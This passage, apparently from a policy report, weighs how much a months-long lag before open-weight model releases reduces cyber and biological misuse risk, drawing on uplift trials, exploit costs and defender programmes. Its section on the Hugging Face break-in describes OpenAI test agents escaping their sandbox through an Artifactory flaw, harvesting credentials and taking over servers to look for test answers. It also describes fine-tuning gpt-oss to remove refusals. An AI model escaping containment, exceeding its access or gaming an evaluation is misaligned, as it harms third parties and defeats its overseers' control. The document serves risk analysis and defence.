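Models help less with the remaining stages. A model can write convincing messages to victims, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes how cheaper models make it easier for hackers to automate and personalise attacks. But the attacker also needs accounts, servers and lists of targets, and must get past the victim's filters. Anthropic itself points out that finding targets, delivering the exploit and escaping detection all take time and resources.

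Criminals who steal data or lock up files still have to get paid. Saxe describes a dark economy that supports them, with payment services, marketplaces for hacking tools, and "access brokers", who sell entry to networks they have already broken into. A model can draft a ransom demand, but it cannot make a victim pay or supply a trustworthy money launderer.

Running an open-weight model privately removes the provider's records as evidence but leaves the other sources, such as the server files that exposed the hacker in Addis Ababa.

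### The ways in that attackers already have

The sceptics' best evidence is that most break-ins use ordinary methods. Axios reports that most attacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Other attackers get in with stolen passwords or through an exposed administration page. In Saxe's experience, skilled testers usually succeed without any AI.

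The Addis Ababa hacker's case is consistent with this. One of the models he used, Claude Opus 4.5, is older than Opus 4.6, which could hardly ever build a Firefox exploit by itself. His attacks therefore probably didn't depend on advanced exploit-writing, and better exploits might not have given him many more victims. Saxe thinks no single task is the bottleneck for most of the criminal world, but that agents able to help with many tasks could transform it.

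This evidence, though, describes how attackers behave while good exploits are scarce. If good exploits became easy to get, attackers would probably keep using their usual methods, but well-defended organisations would be less safe. Strong passwords and prompt updates make an organisation a poor target for the usual methods, but the Firefox attack would have worked even on someone who had installed every available update.

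### Cheap attacks in bulk

A model can also increase the total harm even if it enables no new kind of attack. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, expects that people will be able to point GLM-5.3 Flash at real internet services and have it find and exploit flaws with almost no human involvement. Anyone with some savings could run it day and night, launching attacks "in a for loop", a programmer's term for repeating an instruction for each item on a list.

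Published costs give some idea of whether that would be worth the money. The ExploitBench figure below is the cost of one full run of the test on 41 Chrome flaws. A run cost about 12 times as much with Mythos Preview as with GPT-5.5, according to gentic.news.

| Task | Model | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on one Firefox version | GLM-5.3 | About $1,000, after more than $100,000 of research in all | Worked on all six versions | Ament and colleagues |
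| Attacks on Chrome | GLM-5.3 | About $100,000 in total | None worked | Ament and colleagues |
| Attack on Chrome | GLM-5.3 Flash | $20.40 | Worked reliably | Le Fil IA |
| One run of The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | Unfinished | AISI |
| One run of The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | About $46 | Stalled after step 11 | AISI |
| One run of The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI |
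| Full run of ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | $36,428 | Reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws | gentic.news |

The network runs are so cheap that an attacker could afford to fail nearly every time. If one in 1,000 runs ended in a break-in, at $46 per run, each break-in would cost $46,000 on average. That is less than a tenth of the largest demands in the 2025 extortion case, though many victims refuse to pay. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one for open-weight agents against networks with working defences. Very cheap runs may also be poor value, as DeepSeek V4-Pro's result suggests.

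The economics of exploits are different because an attacker can use one exploit against many people. Firefox has about 200 million users, so whether an exploit cost $1,000 or $100,000 matters much less than how many of them the attacker can reach before they receive the fix.

As break-ins get easier, the later stages of an attack become the limit. A gang with enough negotiators for 20 victims a month gains little from 200 break-ins except the ability to pick the 20 richest victims, so the harm would rise by much less than tenfold. Agents that could also sort stolen files and correspond with victims would raise this limit, which is why Saxe's point about many tasks matters more than any single exploit score.

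### Patching speed as the limit

The time it took to write exploits used to protect people who were slow to patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more after a fix came out to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Anthropic now estimates that one person could turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars, according to The Decoder. Real attackers have also been fast, though speed alone does not prove that they used AI. They exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the programming tool Marimo in under ten hours, Digital Today reports.

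Defenders are slower because companies often have to test a patch before installing it, in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime. Schneier thinks this kind of AI favours defenders, but only if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

The six versions in the Firefox study covered about 40 days, so each was current for a little under a week. An attacker who needed the full two days for an exploit would have had more than four days left to use it on people running the latest version. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, and Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the main release sooner, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them.

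Keeping source code secret may not protect software for long. Mythos Preview worked from compiled Windows programs, without the source code, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this too, though they have not tested it.

Each published fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw, and it protects only the people who install it. This complicates the most hopeful version of the window argument, in which defenders use the lag to find and fix flaws.

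A lag of four to seven months is still useful here. It is much longer than a browser's patch gap, so most users should have installed fixes published early in the lag before an open-weight model can exploit the flaws they repair. But the lag doesn't help with fixes published after that model arrives. Each of those opens a new patch gap that only faster patching can close. For a hospital device that gets one update a year, the lag is too short even for the earlier fixes.

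### Which attackers the model holds back

Amateurs lack nearly everything a cyberattack requires, and a model supplies only some of it. They can already use open-weight models for fraud and simple break-ins, and a few more months of lag will not change that. For a more ambitious attack, they would still need a way to reach victims and collect money. Someone who only wants to cause damage, however, does not need to collect money, though they would still risk arrest.

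Larger states employ people who write exploits, and a better model mainly gives those people more capacity. It could make more difference to a small state that has the money and the targets but few specialists.

The model is most clearly the bottleneck for criminal groups that lack only technical skill. They know how to reach victims, negotiate and launder money, but have had to rely on old flaws and stolen passwords because they could not write exploits or afford to buy them. These groups do not all have to adopt AI themselves, because one competent team with an open-weight model could sell exploits or access to the rest through the markets Saxe describes. That weakens the argument that slow adoption by the average gang will keep the damage small.

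It is less clear whether AI models are what limits large ransomware gangs. Many already have skilled hackers and more ways into networks than they can use, so another exploit would add little. They are limited by staff time, and would benefit from an agent that could run most of an attack unattended. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, which suggests that open-weight models can sometimes do this in simulations.

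M therefore differs between abilities as well as attackers. For break-ins through old flaws and weak passwords, the extra harm from the next open-weight model is probably small, because existing ones are good enough. The extra harm was probably much larger for turning newly released fixes into exploits, but the lag on that ability ended in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 matched what Mythos Preview could do in April. The lag may still be delaying reliable, unattended attacks on well-defended networks, which would most benefit the gangs with the most victims to choose from.

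## Whether AI models are what limits biological attacks

Someone planning a biological attack has fewer shortcuts than a hacker, who can buy an exploit or use a stolen password instead of writing an exploit. The attacker has to obtain a dangerous agent, produce enough of it and release it so that it reaches people, without getting caught or falling ill. Sceptics argue that information is rarely the hardest part. Much of it is already in textbooks and journals, but few people combine the laboratory skill, money and organisation with the wish to kill strangers. If they are right, M is low for biology, and it matters little when an open-weight model catches up.

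Materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study, points out that governments can control the material for a nuclear bomb, but biological agents occur in nature. It names skill at complex laboratory procedures as one of the main barriers.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

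The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In the 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and as far as anyone knows it killed nobody with them. It did far more damage with sarin, a chemical weapon, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sceptics conclude that money and scientists are not enough for a successful biological attack. But some of Aum's failures came from technical mistakes, which a good adviser might have caught.

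In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle whether the FBI was right. If it was, the attacker already had the training, material and laboratory he needed, and an AI model would have added little.

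The main fear is that AI could give a group like Aum some of the expertise Ivins had. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that most of the classic agents, including anthrax, don't scale. A contagious virus would, so much of the testing of AI models concerns virology.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks with a harmless virus. Together, the tasks stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models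 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also got further overall and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

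Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models give no help, but it does suggest fairly strongly that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do.

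Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire the materials or join the steps into one process, which made their task easier than a real attack. It was also harder in some ways, because they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, limits that a determined attacker would not accept.

### Tests on paper

Models help much more with written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials of how much models help with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. The largest effect on accuracy comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio.

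| Trial | Participants | Task | With a model, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI, 2025 | People without a scientific background | Writing instructions for a virology experiment | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible result |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
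| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written tasks on creating a biological threat | At most a mild improvement with GPT-4, which could be chance |

Anthropic's result contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In their own trial, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The comparison may have favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The models' safeguards were not much of an obstacle either, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

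Other tests compare models directly with experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts score about 22% on it, according to Anterola and colleagues. The best model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every expert.

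### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to keep a sample sterile, but the novice still has to do it. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak think people rely too much on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to carry out a documented procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience, but they doubt that every dangerous project requires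 it. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without any teaching, far more than the organisers had expected, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

Bad advice was another cause of failure. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for a task that required choosing the right components before doing any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded, which suggested a failure of manual skill. But many of the 56 had ordered a mixture of right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right components and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage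 may have been as high as 41%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable to begin with, so better advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else to that rate.

This matters for the lag because each generation of models gives better advice without improving users' manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But they compared the advice and did not test whether people with a newer model succeed more often in the lab.

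Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also fail to get all the help a model can give. Experts write the questions in most written tests and use the correct technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. AISI reports the opposite from its internal studies, where novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI has released few details of these studies, so it is hard to say why their results differ from the trial's.

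Trials like Active Site's are also slow. That one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then, on most estimates of the lag, open-weight models had roughly caught up with the models most participants had used. If a laboratory trial takes longer than the lag, its results arrive after an open-weight model has matched the closed model it tested. Written tests are quick enough to provide a warning before then, but they overstate what novices can do.

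### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers played the part of an attacker to estimate how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes that this attacker has strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

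They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on SecureBio's. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests a competing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. The researchers had not given the competing models the same extra training, so the altered model's real lead was probably smaller. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports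 that the company's safety advisers judged even the altered model to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its study was a more serious attempt to find the worst case than a test of refusals would have been. The study's reasons for releasing the weights were that the model was not dangerous enough to reach the threshold and that it added little to what was already available.

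Later open-weight models have weakened the first reason as a guide to open models in general. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. If so, it is probably more capable than ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025 that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The second reason still holds for whoever publishes the next model, because GLM-5.2 is already out, but a model can now be dangerous even if it adds little to the existing risk.

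### People with training and a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested novices, with only a few dozen receiving each kind of help. If one person in 1,000 could turn a model's advice into a working weapon, a group of 77 would have a 93% chance of including no such person. The trial also has little bearing on people who already have laboratory skills.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, separates attackers by what they already have. Lone amateurs gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack expertise and have to do the physical work. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, so it can make more use of the same advice. Insiders can get past some checks that would stop others. States start from a high level, so their relative gain is smaller, but a small improvement can matter more in a well-equipped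 programme.

Tests with experts suggest that trained people do benefit. In a 2026 trial for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had 33 biologists with doctorates plan catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with a model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. SecureBio's scientists tested GPT-5.5 in about 22 hours of conversation and found that its answers gave general direction but left out practical detail. They thought this would limit the help to novices, but that an experienced person might still find the direction useful.

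Scientists have also used closed models for worrying research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases involving dangerous viruses or toxins. In one, a platform resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent requests that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In another case, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic thinks the help they gave was mostly clerical. So safeguards can reduce the help a trained user gets, unless a comparable model elsewhere will answer, and that could be an open-weight model.

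Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody can tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. The scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers.

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to help from an AI model. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because such attacks were very rare before AI.

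Forecasters and experts surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. This implies that they see laboratory skill as an important obstacle but far from the only one. They may overestimate these risks, since they had expected 27% of the trial's model group to complete the core tasks and only 5.2% did. But even an increase much smaller than a doubling would matter if an outbreak could kill millions of people.

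### Months of lag, years of defence

The lag is short compared with the time it takes to protect people from a new disease. Scientists developed vaccines against Covid-19 faster than against any earlier disease, but about 11 months still passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine that December. It took until about October 2021 for half the world's people to receive a first dose. This experience is behind Amodei's claim, in his July statement for Anthropic, that biology favours attackers.

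A vaccine team also cannot start work when the closed model appears, because it does not know which agent an attacker will choose. The lag helps only with defences that work against many agents, such as protective equipment, early detection and spare capacity in vaccine factories, and these take years too. If they take three years on average, Commey's formula, with the same assumptions about attackers as before, gives defenders about an 11% chance of finishing within a five-month window. Doubling the window to ten months raises the chance only to about 18%.

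The lag still shortens people's exposure, but only slightly. Over the ten years after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, a five-month lag cuts the time anyone could use the ability without safeguards by about 4%.

Nobody can recall published weights, but the consequences last longer in biology. Software changes all the time, so much of what a model can attack today will be gone in a few years, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. If a model can help someone make a virus for which people have no immunity or vaccine, the virus will usually be just as dangerous five years after the model comes out, and the model will be just as useful for making it.

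That is a reason to keep some knowledge out of open-weight models permanently, which a lag does not do. Developers have tried removing such material from the training data, with mixed results. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data it used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that this made no substantial difference to the model's biology scores. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, though it is not yet clear how precisely or how well this works in practice.

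## Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers

Keeping a capability closed holds back defenders as well as attackers. In the formula, D is the harm that shut-out defenders could have prevented each month. It matters most in hacking, where both sides use the same models to search the same software for flaws. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave critics of the lag their clearest example.

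### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could write exploits: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters, in order to measure the most they could do. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could install software only through an internal store called Artifactory. A later technical report from OpenAI gives the dates:

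1. On 8 and 9 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might host answers to the test.
2. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset. It passed them on through a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory.
3. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a rigged dataset that made Hugging Face's systems reveal internal credentials. Agents then found a way to make those systems run their own commands.
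4. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one compromised worker, a program that processes datasets, to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. It also describes a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and a weekend of movement through internal systems. It reports less damage than OpenAI's later account, but Hugging Face was still assessing the damage when it published the disclosure.

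The two companies' accounts differ more on who noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face caught it with its own system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. In its first statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. But by OpenAI's own timeline, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. After an earlier alert, on 27 June, staff found agents misusing Artifactory during an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

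To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's staff had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent it to leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. OpenAI doesn't mention the refusals in its statement, but it confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for the investigation when the companies made contact.

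So safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency while doing nothing to stop the attacker, whose safeguards OpenAI had turned down. The case is weaker evidence that defenders in general need open weights, because Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run an open-weight model. Reading a log also takes less skill than carrying out the attack, so a model some months behind the frontier was good enough.

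Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 less than four weeks before the break-in. If Z.ai had waited another month, Hugging Face would have had to try an earlier open-weight model, which might also have been good enough, though nobody has tested this. A closed model could also have done the work if the provider had known who was asking. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, but only after the attack. Hugging Face writes that the episode is no argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident.

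### Who received Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a model that attackers lacked, is the best evidence for the other side.

Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 with some of the largest companies in technology and finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, which CyberScoop says are spread across critical infrastructure sectors. They had to meet Anthropic's security criteria, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

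Most defenders were therefore left out. Anthropic said in June that it would next prioritize more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A typical hospital or small business had no access, though it would still benefit when Microsoft or Cisco fixed a product it used.

According to Anthropic, more than 10,000 serious flaws had been found by late May, and most of the original partners had each found hundreds in their own software. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. That figure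 comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher.

### How many flaws got fixed

The fullest public figures on fixes cover a separate part of the effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
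|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Many flaws had not reached them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through that review, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the other confirmed flaws. It sent the remaining 3,225 reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms.

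Critics think even these figures are generous. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 findings marked as fixed and 1,654 marked as duplicates, and reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports about the widely used data transfer tool. VulnCheck found just 15 additional fixes since September, while Anthropic's total rose from the 421 that VulnCheck noted that month to 629. VulnCheck relies on Anthropic's public ledger, which gives a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, so fixes not yet shown there may explain some of the disagreement.

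In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic withholds the details on the grounds that they would help attackers before users have updated. It has since published a coded fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can check later disclosures against what it recorded at the time.

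On Anthropic's figures, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws between VulnCheck's September count and early November. Even if nobody reported any more, fixing the other 4,458 at that pace would take about two years or longer, far longer than any estimate of the open-weight lag.

But the open-source figures leave out companies' fixes to their own products, which seem to have come much faster. Mozilla's 271 fixes all went into one release. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by late May. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

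An open-weight model would let maintainers scan their own projects without waiting for Anthropic's queue. That would help maintainers whose reports are stuck there, but volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle would only receive more.

Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws Glasswing found. VulnCheck knows of only two that have been exploited among the 442 it attributes to Anthropic. The fixes may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, who already have easier ways to break into systems.

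### Trusted access compared with open weights

Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single arrangement in October with three levels of access, open to any security team that passes its vetting. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and the Glasswing partners moved to it. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

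| | Trusted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June, more since October | Anyone, including attackers |
| Speed | Months earlier, but only after vetting | Months later, with no application |
| Privacy | Code and logs go to the provider or a cloud company | Data can stay on the defender's own machines |
| Price | $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for Mythos Preview, once the credits run out | Free to download, but the user pays for computing |
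| Refusals | Depend on the level of access | Few, and users can remove them |

An open release reaches far more people. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,074 times in a single month, according to its download page. That is not the number of defenders using it, since one team may download a model many times and some downloads will be by attackers. Glasswing covered fewer organisations, but one fix from Microsoft or Mozilla protects everyone who installs it. For flaws in widely used products, it matters more that the maker has a good model than that every customer does. Customers still need help with weaknesses that only they can fix, such as an exposed administration page or a badly configured server.

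Whether vetted access comes soon enough depends on the defender's work. A vetted software maker can start work months before the open model arrives. Someone dealing with a live break-in may have only hours, so an application for access helps only if the provider has already approved it. Defenders can also lose access, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Mythos in June.

Open weights are clearly better for privacy. Hugging Face's log contained working credentials, and none of them left the company's systems. But only organisations that can run a large model themselves get this advantage. A small firm that rents GLM-5.2 from a hosting company still has to send its data to that company.

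Prices are harder to compare. If a code review required a model to read 100 million tokens (word fragments) and write 10 million, it would cost $3,750 at Mythos Preview's prices, which is a trivial expense for a bank but not for a volunteer maintainer. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. For projects that receive Anthropic's credits and donations, however, Anthropic's models are cheaper than open ones.

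Refusals vary widely between levels of trusted access. The Hacker News reports that in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users. They blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Defense Access is meant for defensive work, so a high block rate on attack scenarios may be deliberate. The result does not show whether Defense Access would have accepted Hugging Face's log, a defensive task full of offensive material.

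### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried to combine the two approaches by releasing GLM-5.3 to partners on 14 August, two weeks before the weights were due. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

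The delay applied mainly to the weights. SemiAnalysis notes that people could already use the model through Z.ai's own programming service and coding products. Z.ai therefore had the same control over the model as a closed developer until it published the weights. It did so on 25 August, three days early, according to noze.

That left the partners 11 days, less than the two weeks Anthropic says maintainers take on average to patch a serious flaw after Mythos Preview finds it. Z.ai said its own models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux. According to noze, Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 findings on 18 August, of which the company had disclosed 53 and was keeping 2,383 secret. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it, and a week later anyone could download the model and use it to search for the same flaws. Instead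 of publishing the weights on a set date, Z.ai could have waited until the worst of these flaws were fixed, but that might have taken many months.

Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed companies, and that smaller teams and open-source developers need them too. It launched Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give them access to its models for defensive work. This help doesn't require published weights, and Z.ai could have offered it for longer before the release.

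GLM-5.3's strengths may suit defenders better than attackers. In Z.ai's own tests, it was about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 130 in six, compared with 181 and 247 for Mythos 5. Defenders can often fix a flaw without a working exploit, but attackers need one, so an open model that has caught up only at finding flaws would help defenders more. That advantage is fragile because exploit skills can improve quickly. GLM-5.2 had completed only 39 tasks in six hours, so one round of further training more than tripled the score, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3's exploits can already work on real software.

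### An attacker needs only one gap

Both sides can search the same code with the same model, but a defender has much more to do afterwards. Hugging Face divides the defender's work into finding flaws, verifying them, coordinating with the people responsible and getting the fix to users. So far, AI has mainly sped up the first stage. An attacker needs only one flaw that works against one worthwhile victim, and can ignore every failed attempt.

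A calculation shows why faster searching helps attackers. Suppose a company has 100 possible ways in and has closed 95% of them. An attacker who has time to check only five at random has a 77% chance of finding nothing. An attacker with an AI model that can check all 100 will almost certainly find an opening. To restore the 77% chance, the company would have to cut the share it leaves open to about a twentieth of what it was, from 5% to about 0.26%.

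Real networks are less fragile than this. An attacker who gets through one opening may reach only a machine with nothing valuable on it, and every attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Intruders at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access, but the company's monitoring still caught them. Defenders can use models to watch for attacks as well as to prevent them, and they can do so without first closing every gap.

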